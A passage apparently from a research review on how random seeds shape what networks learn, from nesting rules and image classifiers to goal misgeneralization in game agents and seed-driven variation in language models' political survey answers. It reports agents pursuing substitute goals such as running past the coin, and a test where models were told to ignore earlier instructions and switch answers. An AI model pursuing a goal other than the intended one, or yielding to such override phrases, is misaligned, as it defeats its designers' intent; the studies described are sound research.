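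Attention patterns on familiar strings also helped predict which rule a network would follow, but they did not implement that rule. Li and colleagues looked for attention heads that picked out the places where the nesting rule was broken in these strings. Among networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected most of the test strings. But 32% of the networks that rejected most test strings had no such head, and disabling the most common type of head made networks follow the nesting rule more closely.

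Parentheses are a very simple language, so the follow-up also included 79 networks that turned English statements into questions. The correct rule is to move the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front. Moving the first auxiliary instead produces nonsense for a sentence like "My unicorn that doesn't wait does move the dogs". In the training sentences, the first auxiliary was always the main clause's auxiliary, and the networks again split into two groups on new sentences.

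Some runs don't settle on a rule. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) tested networks on unfamiliar sentences every 2,000 training steps. Some runs soon settled on one rule, while others switched back and forth throughout training. Yet training loss and accuracy on familiar sentences were steady and about the same for every seed. For an unstable run, the rule a researcher finds depends on when training stops. Some seeds stayed unstable with every mixture of training sentences tested.

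### Where the seed matters little

After long training, the seed has almost no effect on a network's accuracy on familiar data. Jordan trained networks to classify CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures of ten kinds of object. After 64 passes through the data, average accuracy was 94.42%, and the best and worst of 60,000 runs were 1.4 percentage points apart. That gap looks like a real difference, since researchers have competed over smaller ones.

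To check, Jordan split the 10,000 test pictures into two halves. The quarter of runs that did best on the first half were only 0.02% better than average on the second. Luck with particular test pictures explained almost the whole gap. In twin researchers' terms, the test had almost no reliability as a measure of differences between runs. Runs that made only four passes through the training data did differ in quality, and those that did well on one half tended to do well on the other.

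After long training, a network's mistakes behave almost like separate coin flips. Of the 60,000 networks, 36.2% classified one picture correctly and 60.7% another. If the two results were unrelated, $0.362 \times 0.607 = 21.97\%$ of the networks would get both right, and the actual figure was 21.83%. For $n$ test pictures, where a share $\varepsilon_i$ of the runs get picture $i$ wrong, unrelated mistakes would give the error rate a variance of

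$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)$$

This predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 percentage points, and Jordan observed 0.149.

Equally good networks can still make different judgements. Earlier work that Jordan cites found that two independently trained networks disagree about as often as each is wrong, which here would be on about one picture in eighteen. The 100 BERTs disagreed less than half as often as they were wrong, probably because they all started from the same pretrained model.

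Jordan's finding has exceptions. Runs differed in real quality when the test pictures were of a different kind from the training pictures, and when researchers fine-tuned a larger version of BERT, which is an unstable process.

Networks that generate pictures also vary little between seeds. In *The FID Lottery*, drawing a new batch of pictures from the same trained model changed its quality score by about 0.4%, and retraining the model with a new seed changed the score 3.2 times as much. That is still enough variation that a researcher who trains one model of each design could easily mistake a lucky seed for a better design.

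Evidence on language models comes mostly from PolyPythias, which van der Wal and colleagues released in 2025. The suite adds nine training runs with new seeds to each of several small language models. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) looked for attention heads that link an ambiguous word such as "lamb" to the word that settles its meaning ("marinated" or "friendly"). They repeated part of the analysis on every PolyPythias seed of the smallest model to check that their findings did not depend on a single run.

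Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, used PolyPythias to follow how runs drift apart and come together during training. They compared five seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. A language model gives a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word, and the researchers measured how far apart two models' probabilities $p$ and $q$ were with

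$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_s p(s)\log_2\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}$$

which is 0 when the models agree completely. If only two words were possible, and one model gave them 90% and 10% while the other gave them 60% and 40%, the result would be 0.33 bits.

At the start, all the models gave every word about the same probability, so they were already fairly similar. Between steps 16 and 256 they became much more alike as they learned how common each word is. They then diverged sharply until about step 2,000, as they began to use the surrounding words. After that they slowly became more similar again, and larger models did so faster. The smallest models finished about as far apart as they had started.

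All the models kept getting better at predicting text throughout training, even while they were diverging. They approached the same target in different ways, and the larger models got close enough to it that they ended up similar to one another. The two noughts-and-crosses programs are similar in that they disagree early on and converge with enough play.

The models agreed best on common words and grammatical words such as "the". They agreed less on nouns, verbs and adjectives, and they were further apart on rare words at the end of training than at the beginning. Fehlauer and colleagues tested only 4,662 words and word pieces, and even their largest model is tiny by current standards. The trend with size suggests that much larger models would agree more closely, but the study can't show whether this holds for rare words or for things like opinions and refusals.

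### Equal scores, different networks

The PolyPythias runs also resemble one another in overall performance. Yet runs that look equally good when pretraining ends can still learn differently afterwards. Yang and Park (2026) showed this in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, using an artificial world of 5,175 cities. They trained 278 small Transformers, identical except for their seeds, on statements such as the distance between two cities. Each city had only a code name, so a network had to work out the map from the statements.

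The researchers then fine-tuned every network to find the angle between two lines, each joining a pair of cities. In the training examples, all four cities were in the Americas or all four were elsewhere. The test examples combined cities from both groups. Although the networks' final pretraining losses were within 5% of each other, their test accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%. Only 15 of the 278 networks reached 30%, and 216 did no better than a low baseline.

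Neither pretraining loss nor accuracy on familiar examples was a good guide to which networks would do well. Of the 27 networks with the lowest loss, only two were among the 15 good ones. Changing the seed for fine-tuning made much less difference than changing the seed for pretraining. Good performance depended on the combination of starting weights and the order of examples. A good run's starting weights did no better than other weights when paired with another run's order, and its order did no better than other orders when paired with another run's weights.

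The good networks had better internal representations. Yang and Park trained two unlucky networks to copy a good network's internal activity, and their accuracy after fine-tuning rose to 28% and 27%. When they instead trained an unlucky network to copy the good network's answers, accuracy stayed at 7%. Copying internal activity also worked between seeds of two PolyPythias models, in one case raising accuracy from 25.6% to 40.3% on questions that require combining two facts.

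Turkheimer's account of human development includes a similar idea, that an event's effect on people depends on who they have already become. The city world is artificial, and even the best network got only half the test right, so the size of the effect may not carry over to ordinary language models. But the study shows that two learners can behave almost identically and then respond very differently to the same lesson.

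Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, found another difference that accuracy doesn't reveal, in certified robustness. They trained ten networks to read handwritten digits and ten to detect frost in photographs of Mars. They then checked each network on 100 test pictures, using a program that tries to prove that no change to a picture, up to a chosen small size, would alter the network's answer. A network's certified robustness is the share of pictures for which the proof succeeds.

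Among the digit networks, the standard deviation was 0.057 percentage points for accuracy and 28.9 for certified robustness. Among the frost networks, it was 0.198 for accuracy and up to 11.8 for certified robustness. Accuracy varied less partly because Le and Cao stopped training each network as soon as it reached a set accuracy. The program that tried to prove robustness stopped after five minutes, so a network it failed to certify may still be robust.

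Still, the variation in the digit networks isn't due to luck with particular pictures. Le and Cao followed Jordan's method and split the 100 pictures into halves, and the networks' robustness on one half correlated with their robustness on the other at 0.97 or more. They report that Jordan's correlation for accuracy was only 0.03. With the frost pictures, the correlation for robustness was as low as 0.31, so a frost network that looks robust on one set of pictures may not be robust on another.

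### When two runs will agree

Suppose that a given design and dataset lead to one outcome in a share $p$ of runs, and to another in the rest. The chance that two runs differ is then

$$2p(1-p)$$

which is at most 50%, when $p$ is one half, and falls to about 2% when $p$ is 99%. The table applies this to the experiments above.

| Networks | Outcomes across seeds | Chance that two runs differ |
|---|---|---|
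| One-layer Transformers with weight decay (Li and colleagues) | All 60 counted | About 0% |
| One-layer Transformers without weight decay (the same study) | 18 of 30 used the first symbol | 48% |
| Image Transformers fine-tuned on squiggles (Tartaglini and colleagues) | 4 of 5 handled new kinds of picture | 32% |
| Transformers that learned about cities (Yang and Park) | 15 of 278 did well on the new task | 10% |

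The figure for the image models is very uncertain, since four successes in five runs are consistent with a true share anywhere from about 30% to 99%.

Runs agree when $p$ is close to 0 or 1. Training data that separate the rival rules can push it there, as in the two-weight example, and so can a network design with a strong built-in preference, as with the LSTMs. Runs can still agree on a wrong answer, as most pairs of city networks would, because both had failed.

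Chance matters most when an outcome could easily go either way. In the city experiment, the fine-tuning seed had a large effect only on networks near the boundary between doing well and doing badly. Among the digit networks, robustness varied most when the pictures were allowed to change by an amount at which about half the proofs succeeded.

The random seed can also affect when a network learns to generalize. Some networks memorize their training examples and only much later start to get new ones right, a delay called grokking. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) tested ten settings with five seeds each and found that the time until this change typically varied by about 8% between seeds. In one setting, the change came so late that chance could decide whether it happened within the limit of 150,000 steps. A network that was only slightly slower could then seem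 unable to generalize.

A score on familiar data doesn't show how finely balanced the outcomes are, so a researcher has to train several networks and test them on cases where the rival rules give different answers. Several may not be enough if good runs are rare. If only 15 in 278 runs turn out well, the chance of getting at least one good network is about 24% with five networks and about 95% with 54.

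## Agents trained on the same reward that pursue different goals

After training an agent on reward, researchers can put it in a new environment and watch what it pursues. Agents trained on the same reward function sometimes pursue different goals, and in a large set of maze experiments, changing only the random seed was enough to cause this.

### Two features that always appear together

The two-weight network in the previous section becomes a learner with preferences if its inputs describe an object and its output predicts the reward the object will bring. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be 1 or 0 depending on whether the object has each of two features, such as a colour and a shape. An object brings a reward of 1 if it has the first feature and 0 if it doesn't, but every object in training has both features.

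The training rule, known as gradient descent, is the same as before, with the reward as the right answer. After each training object, the sum and the difference of the weights change by

$$\Delta(w_1+w_2) = 2\eta\,[1-(w_1+w_2)], \qquad \Delta(w_1-w_2) = 0$$

where $\eta$ is again the size of the step. The sum climbs to 1, and the difference stays wherever it started.

Two learners, A and B, differ only in their starting weights. A starts at (0.4, 0), a gap of +0.4, and B at (0, 0.4), a gap of −0.4. If $\eta$ is 0.1, both sums are within 0.01 of 1 after 20 objects. A ends at (0.7, 0.3) and B at (0.3, 0.7), and both predict every training reward correctly. Each learner then chooses between an object that has only the first feature and one that has only the second. A predicts rewards of 0.7 and 0.3, so it takes the first object and gets the reward. B predicts the reverse, so it takes the second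 and gets nothing.

Suppose instead that a share $p$ of the training objects have just one feature, each equally often. On average, the difference now moves too:

$$\Delta(w_1-w_2) = \frac{\eta p}{2}\,[1-(w_1-w_2)]$$

Both learners now end at (1, 0), but the difference changes slowly when $p$ is small. If 2% of objects have a single feature, B needs about 340 objects before it stops preferring the wrong one. If only 0.1% do, it needs about 6,700.

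The learners can also agree for a worse reason. Suppose the features always coincide again, but the second registers three times as strongly, so that $x_2 = 3$ whenever it is present. Because the size of each update depends on the strength of the feature, the second now gets most of the credit. A ends at (0.46, 0.18), so it predicts a reward of 0.46 from the first feature alone and 3 × 0.18 = 0.54 from the second. B predicts −0.02 and 1.02. Both choose the unrewarded object, so a researcher who compared their choices would find no effect of the starting weights.

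### CoinRun and other games

The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin behaved like these last two learners. Langosco and colleagues, who first posted the work in 2021, found the same error with several random seeds. They call it goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal other than the one the reward was meant to teach. They distinguish it from a capability failure, in which the agent stops doing anything sensible.

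To make this distinction precise, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of an agent's path. One assumes that the agent is heading for a target, and averages over all possible targets. The other assumes that it follows fixed reflexes, such as always turning left at a wall, and averages over all possible sets of reflexes. An agent has misgeneralized its goal if it earns little reward but the first explanation makes its path more probable than the second does. They tried this on paths they had generated in a small grid world. A path that led efficiently to the wrong square had a 0.9999 probability of coming from a goal-directed agent, while a path that wandered mostly at random had a probability of 0.07. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in bigger worlds, so for the video games they had to judge goals from what the agents did.

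The CoinRun agent's goal is hard to state because the two parts of its network learned different substitutes for the coin from the same rewards in the same run. The actor picks moves, and the critic estimates how much reward is coming. The critic's estimate was highest near the wall at the end of the level, and whether a coin was in view made no noticeable difference. If the actor shared that goal, it would stop at the wall. But when the researchers let the agent walk through the wall, it kept going right all 114 times it got there.

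CoinRun is still the standard illustration of the problem and appears in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The report describes the agent as going to where the coin used to be, which fits the critic better than the actor.

Langosco and colleagues found similar errors in other games:

- **Cheese in a maze:** The cheese was always in the upper right corner during training. When the researchers moved it, the agent went to the corner anyway.
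- **Keys and chests:** The agent got a reward only for opening chests, each of which used up a key, and in training there were twice as many chests as keys. In tests with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. Sometimes it got stuck trying to reach the keys displayed in its own inventory.
- **Line or gem:** The agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem in 89% of 102 tests.

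They suggest that agents tend to learn substitute goals that are simpler than the intended one or come up more often. Keys, for example, come up more often because an agent picks up a key before every chest it opens.

More varied training levels reduced the error, as the two-feature example predicts. When the coin was placed randomly in just 2% of the training levels, agents missed it far less often in tests, and larger shares helped more. The researchers made the coin invisible to measure how often an agent that ignored it would hit it by accident. Even agents that had only seen coins at the far right hit visible coins slightly more often than this, so they may have been weakly attracted to the coin.

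The cheese maze required more variety. The researchers placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right, and made the region larger for some agents than for others. Agents trained with larger regions found the cheese more often in tests, but they still relied partly on location until the region was quite large. This is surprising because even a small region contains levels where going to the corner isn't enough to reach the cheese.

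### A thousand maze agents

Langosco's agents made the same choice whatever the seed. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, reexamined the test with the line and the gem and found that this consistency was partly an accident of the test. The agents saw a shrunken version of the screen in which lines disappeared about half of the time and gems only about 20%, so an agent that seemed to prefer the yellow gem to the red line often couldn't see the line.

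They rebuilt the game with small mazes, no dead ends and objects in pure colours that never disappeared. This cut a training run from about 40 hours to 40 minutes, so they could train more than 1,000 agents and test them in over 10 million episodes. The agents in each group had the same reward function and settings and differed only in their seeds.

Each agent played 1,000 test mazes that contained two objects. Its preference was the share of mazes in which it reached a particular object first. Agents heading for one object stepped on the other by accident about 20% of the time when the other was invisible, so the researchers counted 80% as a full preference. They measured competence by the number of steps an agent took to reach an object, which was about 4 for a trained agent and 96 for one moving at random.

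| Object in training | Background | Choice in the test | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line | Textured | Red line or yellow gem | Most strongly preferred the gem, and several had no preference |
| Yellow line | Textured | Green line or yellow gem | Many preferred the line, others the gem |
| Yellow line | Textured | Blue line or yellow gem | All preferred the gem, but some became less competent |
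| Yellow line | Black | Red line or green line | Roughly even split, with many showing no strong preference |
| Red line | Black | Yellow line or red gem | Roughly even split |

Each row describes 100 agents, and the first three rows describe the same 100. A blog summary of the study, *Colour versus shape goal misgeneralization in reinforcement learning*, uses two of these agents to illustrate the problem. Agent-3016, named after its seed, went for the green line, and Agent-3472 went for the yellow gem. Both were fully competent, and their training scores would not have distinguished them.

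Ramanauskas and Şimşek think some agents seem to care about shape and others about colour because they detect the goal through different colour channels. A computer stores a picture as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so a yellow line shows up in both of those channels. An agent can learn to find the line through either one, and nothing in training favours one over the other. An agent that relies on the red channel can't see a green line on a black background, so it goes for the yellow gem and appears to prefer yellow.

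They tested this idea on the agents trained with black backgrounds. An agent that relies on the green channel should prefer a green line to a red one. It should also prefer a yellow gem to a red line, because only the gem shows up in the green channel. Agents with a stronger preference for the green line also tended to have a stronger preference for the yellow gem ($R^2$ = 0.56, a correlation of about 0.75).

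That is a strong relationship, but it leaves a lot unexplained. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the gem, so shape must also have mattered to it. The agents trained on a red line are a bigger problem for the theory. Red shows up in only one channel against black, so Ramanauskas and Şimşek expected all of these agents to learn the same thing. The agents split about evenly instead, and the researchers say they can't explain why.

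To look for rare cases, the researchers also trained 512 agents to reach a white line and tested each on 11 pairs of objects. A white line appears in all three channels, which gives a network even more ways to find it. Only Agent-439 strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly competent. Another agent did worse than random movement when both lines were in a single channel, and was strongly drawn to purple lines.

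Agent-439's behaviour is probably a real property of that agent, even though a search of 512 agents on many measures will find some oddities. With 1,000 mazes per test, luck with particular mazes would move a preference by only a percentage point or two. It is much less certain how common such agents are, because one case in 512 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 90 to 1 in 20,000.

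In this study, the seed set both the starting weights and the training mazes, so the agents also had slightly different experiences, and the results can't show which difference mattered. Ramanauskas and Şimşek loosely compare the starting weights to a person's genes and the training mazes to the environment. But as in the earlier comparison with twins, starting weights are more like chance in brain development than like genes.

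Seeds can also change how skilled an agent is, which is different from changing its goal. *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) concerns agents that receive their goal as part of their input, so they have no goal of their own. Their success rates in the final tests still ranged from about 26% to 67% across seeds, although their training statistics were similar. Without measuring competence, Ramanauskas and Şimşek could not have distinguished agents like these from agents with different goals.

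A reviewer said that the maze study could be a "microscopic examination of something irrelevant", and the blog summary agrees. Larger systems process richer images, in which few objects differ by a single colour channel. The result is still useful here because it is so simple. Agents trained on the same reward function split roughly evenly between two goals, and both groups were fully competent.

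### Looking for the levels that separate two goals

Varying 2% of levels can fix CoinRun, but in other training sets there may be thousands of ways in which levels could vary, and the few that separate the intended goal from a substitute may be very rare. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) studied how rare these distinguishing levels can be before training fails, and whether a training method can find them by itself.

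If the cheese is in the corner in 99% of training levels and reaching it is worth 1, an agent that always runs to the corner scores 0.99 on average, while a perfect agent scores 1. No real training run reaches exactly the best possible score, so a run could easily stop at 0.99. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that an agent that pursues the substitute goal everywhere can count as successfully trained if the share of levels where the two goals lead to different behavior is no larger than the margin by which training falls short of the best possible score.

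Their remedy is to train on regret instead of average score. The regret of an agent's policy $\pi$ (its way of choosing actions) on a level $\theta$ is how far it falls short of the best possible score there:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

where $V$ is the expected score. The agent that runs to the corner has a regret of 0 on ordinary levels and 1 on the rare ones. A second program, the adversary, chooses training levels on which the agent's regret is highest. As long as the agent ignores the cheese, the adversary will keep giving it levels with the cheese somewhere else. The researchers prove that if the agent's worst-case regret is close to the lowest achievable, the agent will also score close to the best possible on any mixture of levels from the same set. This holds even if nobody knows in advance what the substitute goal is.

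The experiments only partly matched this. The researchers built three grid worlds and varied the share of separating levels from 0.001% to 10%. With ordinary training, agents needed about 10% to learn the right goal in a cheese-in-the-corner maze and in a version of keys and chests. In a maze where the cheese usually lay on a dish, about 1% was enough. The methods that chose levels by regret all succeeded in the corner maze at 1%, and some succeeded at lower shares.

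Regret is difficult to estimate because it requires knowing the best possible score. A program can instead use the highest score the agent has ever achieved on a level, but this worked badly for keys and chests. An agent seldom does well by luck in a level with few chests, so its best score there stays low, its estimated regret is small, and the adversary passes over the levels the agent most needs. One of the more advanced methods did worse than ordinary training for this reason. When the researchers gave it the true best score, it learned the right goal in all three worlds at every share they tested above zero.

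These results are averages over several seeds, so they don't show whether having too few separating levels makes most runs slightly wrong or a few runs completely wrong. For CoinRun 2% was enough, and for the corner maze 10% was, which suggests that there is no universal threshold. Agents need more separating levels when the substitute is easy to learn, as with the strong second feature in the worked example. Each comparison used the same reward function throughout.

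### Goals left over from earlier training

An agent may also have received other rewards in the past. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 298 agents in mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Many were then trained to reach a different target. The researchers tested each agent on every possible pair from 24 objects, including some colours and shapes it had never seen, and recorded which object it reached first.

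Training involved only one rewarded object at a time, so it did not determine what an agent should do with most of these pairs. The agents' choices were fairly consistent anyway. Brown and Young used each agent's choices to give every object a score, much as chess ratings are calculated from game results. For about 90% of the pairs they had left out of the calculation, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often.

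Shape influenced these choices more than colour did, the reverse of what Langosco and colleagues found with the line and the gem. Brown and Young attribute this to the kind of network they used. Neither study shows that agents in general favour one over the other.

Features from the first stage kept their value after the second, even when the second target didn't have them. To explain this, Brown and Young assume that an object's value to an agent is the sum of the values of its features, and that training adjusts those values until the current target is worth a fixed amount. In a simplified version, all feature values start at 0 and change at the same rate, and training raises the target's value to 1. The table shows three training histories.

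| Training history | Value of cross | Value of red | Value of black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black cross only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Red cross, then black cross | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Black cross, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

In the second row, training on the red cross gives 0.5 each to "cross" and "red". A black cross is then already worth 0.5, so training on it adds only 0.25 to each of its features. "Black" therefore gets half the value it would have had without the earlier stage. Agents in the first two rows have just trained on the same reward, and both value a black cross at 1. But given a choice between a red ring and a black ring, the first agent will take the black one and the second the red one.

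Brown and Young saw each part of this pattern in their agents. Old values persisted, and shared features grew stronger and held back the learning of new ones. Their full model also allows some features to be easier to learn than others and lets agents confuse features with one another. It has 57 adjustable settings for all 298 agents, whereas each agent's network has 4.8 million weights. Brown and Young fitted the model only to agents trained in one stage, and it then predicted the behaviour of agents trained in two.

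So the agents' goals were path-dependent, meaning they depended on the history of learning, but in a largely predictable way. The order of the stages mattered less than the example suggests, since a version of the model that ignored order did almost as well as the full one. The study can't show how much the seed adds, because it used only one seed for each training history. Brown and Young argue that the many similar histories partly make up for this, but repeating the study with several seeds for each history would be a better test.

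### When reward fails to settle the goal

The CoinRun reward is well defined on every test level, but in training the coin was always at the end of the level. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) contains a formal proof about cases like this. Suppose the intended goal and another goal have exactly the same best policies in every training situation, but somewhere outside training, every policy that is best for the other goal does very badly on the intended one. Then a training method that could produce any competent agent with the best training score could produce one that pursues the wrong goal.

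An agent that competently pursues the second goal everywhere gets the best possible score throughout training, so nothing in training rules it out. This doesn't show that the wrong goal is likely. That depends on things outside the reward function, such as which features a network learns easily, its starting weights and what it learned before.

When the features a network could use are about equally easy to learn, the seed can determine which goal it learns, as seems to have happened with the red and green channels. When one feature is much easier to learn, every seed leads to the same goal, even if the reward fits other goals too. Repeating a run with new seeds can therefore reveal that a reward fits more than one goal, but agreement between the runs doesn't prove that it fits only one.

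Changing the seed can even make more difference than changing the reward. *Why2Speak* (2026) compares two training objectives, one that rewards accuracy and one that rewards faithful reasoning, with three seeds each. On its measure of "behavioral dependence", the accuracy runs scored 0.046, −0.070 and 0.110, and the faithfulness runs scored 0.080, 0.110 and 0.063. Six runs are very few, and the paper measures behaviour rather than goals, but a researcher who had trained only one agent per objective could have found either objective scoring higher, depending on the seeds.

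In the line and gem experiment, the agent was trained with a reward for reaching a yellow line, which doesn't determine whether it should choose a red line or a yellow gem. As Langosco and colleagues acknowledge, an agent that takes the gem has made a mistake only if the designer wanted lines. More varied levels could teach an agent to prefer the line, and a search for levels with high regret could find the ones that matter. But both methods need a reward for the objects in those levels, so somebody would first have to decide whether a yellow gem should count. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is reliable in such levels, but they warn that in practice it may be wrong in unusual cases like these.

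## How much the values of language models vary between training runs

Companies train language models in two phases. In pretraining, a network learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, and the result is called a base model. In later training, the network learns from much smaller sets of example answers, human preferences or rewards. Two finished models can therefore express different values because their pretraining runs differed, because their later data or rewards differed, or because their later training used different seeds. As a rough sum, a model's score on some measure of its values is

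$$Y = P + D + S$$

where $P$ is the contribution of the pretraining run, $D$ that of the later data or reward, and $S$ that of the later seed. This resembles the ACE model for twins and has the same weakness. How much of the variation each part explains depends on how widely it varies among the models in the study. The parts can also interact, as in the city experiment by Yang and Park, where the later seed mattered much only for borderline pretrained networks.

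Fehlauer and colleagues found that the general predictions of larger language models grow more alike across seeds late in training, but the models' opinions could still differ. Pretraining a large model repeatedly is expensive, so most studies of $P$ compare base models from different developers, which differ in much more than the seed.

### Partisan answers in the training data

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, measured the effects of later data and later seeds on the same models. They took 200 Pew Research Center survey questions on which the most common answer among American Democrats differed from the most common answer among Republicans. They reworded some of these questions in 25 ways each and trained the models on the rewordings. In each training set, a fixed share of the answers matched the most common Democratic answer and the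 rest matched the most common Republican one. The Democratic share ran from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points, which gave eleven mixtures.

The researchers trained three base models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B-Base and OLMo-2-7B, each with seven or eight billion weights. They then counted the questions on which a model's answer matched the Democratic majority, $n_D$, and the Republican majority, $n_R$. The agreement score is

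$$\text{Agr} = \frac{n_D}{n_D + n_R}$$

so a model that matches Democrats on 70 questions and Republicans on 30 scores 0.70.

All five training paths began with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. One path stopped there, and the other four added direct preference optimization (DPO), group relative policy optimization (GRPO), or both, in either order. DPO uses pairs of answers and raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model produces several answers to a question, each answer gets a reward, and training makes the answers with higher rewards more likely.

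Depending on the mixture, the eleven Llama models had agreement scores from 0.00 to 0.99 after supervised fine-tuning. The scores were more lopsided than the training data. Llama scored 0.72 after training on 60% Democratic answers and 0.26 after training on 40%. On questions that had not appeared in training in any wording, the scores moved in the same direction but by less, and they levelled off once the mixture was more lopsided than about 70 to 30.

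### How much the seed added

Liu and colleagues then repeated all five paths with two more seeds, for the party questions only. The seed set the order of the examples, the starting values of the weights that fine-tuning added to the base model, and the answers sampled during reinforcement learning. At each mixture $i$ they calculated the standard deviation $s_i$ of the agreement score across the three seeds, and they combined the eleven results as a root mean square:

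$$\text{RMS} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{11}\sum_{i=1}^{11} s_i^2}$$

| Training path | Llama | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.042 | 0.033 | 0.023 |
| Supervised, then DPO | 0.023 | 0.023 | 0.012 |
| Supervised, then GRPO | 0.025 | 0.064 | 0.064 |
| Supervised, then DPO, then GRPO | 0.036 | 0.033 | 0.037 |
| Supervised, then GRPO, then DPO | 0.056 | 0.018 | 0.076 |

These figures are standard deviations, so comparing them with the full range of 0.00 to 0.99 would be unfair. Eleven scores spaced evenly from 0 to 1 have a standard deviation of 0.33, about eight times the 0.042 that seeds produced in Llama after supervised fine-tuning. Between the 40% and 60% mixtures, Llama's score rose by about 0.023 for each percentage point of Democratic answers, so one standard deviation between seeds has the same effect as changing the mixture by about two points. The seed would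 matter as much as the data if two developers had almost the same mixture, and much less if their mixtures differed by ten points or more.

Reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning roughly doubled the seed's effect in Qwen and nearly tripled it in OLMo. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is because the model generates its own training material during reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, the seed changes only the order of the examples, while in GRPO it can change the answers the model produces and therefore the rewards it receives.

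Suppose a model gives the rewarded answer to some question 5% of the time, and training samples eight answers. There is a 66% chance that none of the eight is the rewarded one, in which case they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from that question. With another seed, the rewarded answer might turn up, and training would then make it more likely. The flies that got a shock only when they stepped on green could diverge for the same reason.

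This explanation also fits the effect of putting DPO before GRPO, which cut the seed's effect from 0.064 to 0.033 in Qwen and to 0.037 in OLMo. DPO made the models more confident, so their answers probably varied less by chance. But it doesn't explain why adding GRPO to supervised fine-tuning reduced the seed's effect in Llama. The difference between the models may be partly luck. Three seeds give a poor estimate of a standard deviation, and averaging over eleven mixtures helps less than it seems to, because for each seed all eleven GRPO runs started from the same supervised model.

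### What survey answers show

A survey answer shows which option a model picks in a particular format, so Liu and colleagues tested how much the format mattered. Asking which statement was closer to the model's "own view", or adding that there was no right answer, made little difference. Labelling the options with letters instead of numbers made the scores depend much less on the training mixture.

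Reversing the order of the options had the most striking effect. In most cases, models trained on more Democratic answers now gave more Republican ones. These models seem to have learned partly to prefer certain option numbers, whatever the options said. On many survey questions the numbers run from strong agreement to strong disagreement, so this may also account for some of the shift on questions absent from training. Models that companies had already trained to follow instructions were also sensitive to the order. On about half the questions, three of them chose differently with the options reversed than they did in the other formats.

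Researchers can't detect this problem by giving a model the same questionnaire again, because it would pick the same numbers. The score could have high reliability, as the term is used in twin studies, and still measure something other than an opinion. The seed results therefore show how much training runs vary in their answers to this kind of question, but perhaps not how much they would vary in their advice to a user about gun control.

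Two models with similar scores can also differ in how easily their answers change. Liu and colleagues told Llama models to ignore earlier instructions and choose the other party's answer. Among models that leaned Democratic after two stages of training, those that had already leaned Democratic after the first stage switched on 14% of the relevant questions, while those that had been neutral after the first stage switched on 39%.

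The models' scores on the opinion survey also did not consistently predict their results on three standard tests of social bias. This may reflect what the tests measure as much as what the models learned, but it is a reason not to treat a survey score as a summary of a model's values.

*PoliticsBench* (2026) tested eight models with role-play over several turns instead of a questionnaire. Seven leaned left, scoring between 19 and 39 on a scale from −100 to 100, and no model's overall score moved by more than 8.5 points between the first and last stages. So a model's political leanings can stay fairly steady when the test is more like a conversation. Because the models came from different developers, comparing their scores can't separate the effects of pretraining, later training data and seeds.

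### Leanings that come from the base model

How much of $P$ survives depends partly on the training method used in $D$. Liu and colleagues retrained the eleven Llama models, whose scores ranged from 0.00 to 0.99, on each of the eleven mixtures. A second round of supervised fine-tuning brought every model back to about 0.5 when the new data were roughly balanced. DPO on balanced data left the models close to where they had started. Some of the training paths that included GRPO could not restore balance to certain models with any mixture.

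Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tried to separate the three sources for cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from rational judgement. They tested 32 biases, including stereotyping, loss aversion and favouring one's own group. For each, they compared a neutral question with a version designed to trigger the bias. To test anchoring, for example, they asked models how much of a budget to allocate, with or without first mentioning 74%. Scores ran from −1 to 1, where 0 meant that the trigger made no difference.

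The researchers took two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, whose developers had fine-tuned them on different sets of instructions. They fine-tuned each base model on both sets, with three seeds for each combination, making twelve models. Models fine-tuned on the same instructions should have had similar scores if the biases came from the instructions, while models with the same base should have had similar scores if the biases came from pretraining.

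The base model mattered more than the instruction data. On average, a model's 32 scores were 12% further from those of models with the other base than from those of models with the same base. Grouping the models by instruction data instead gave a gap of only 4%. Groups of independently trained models based on Llama 2 and Mistral showed the same pattern. The 12% gap is modest, though, and the two base models differed in design and training text as well as in the pretraining run.

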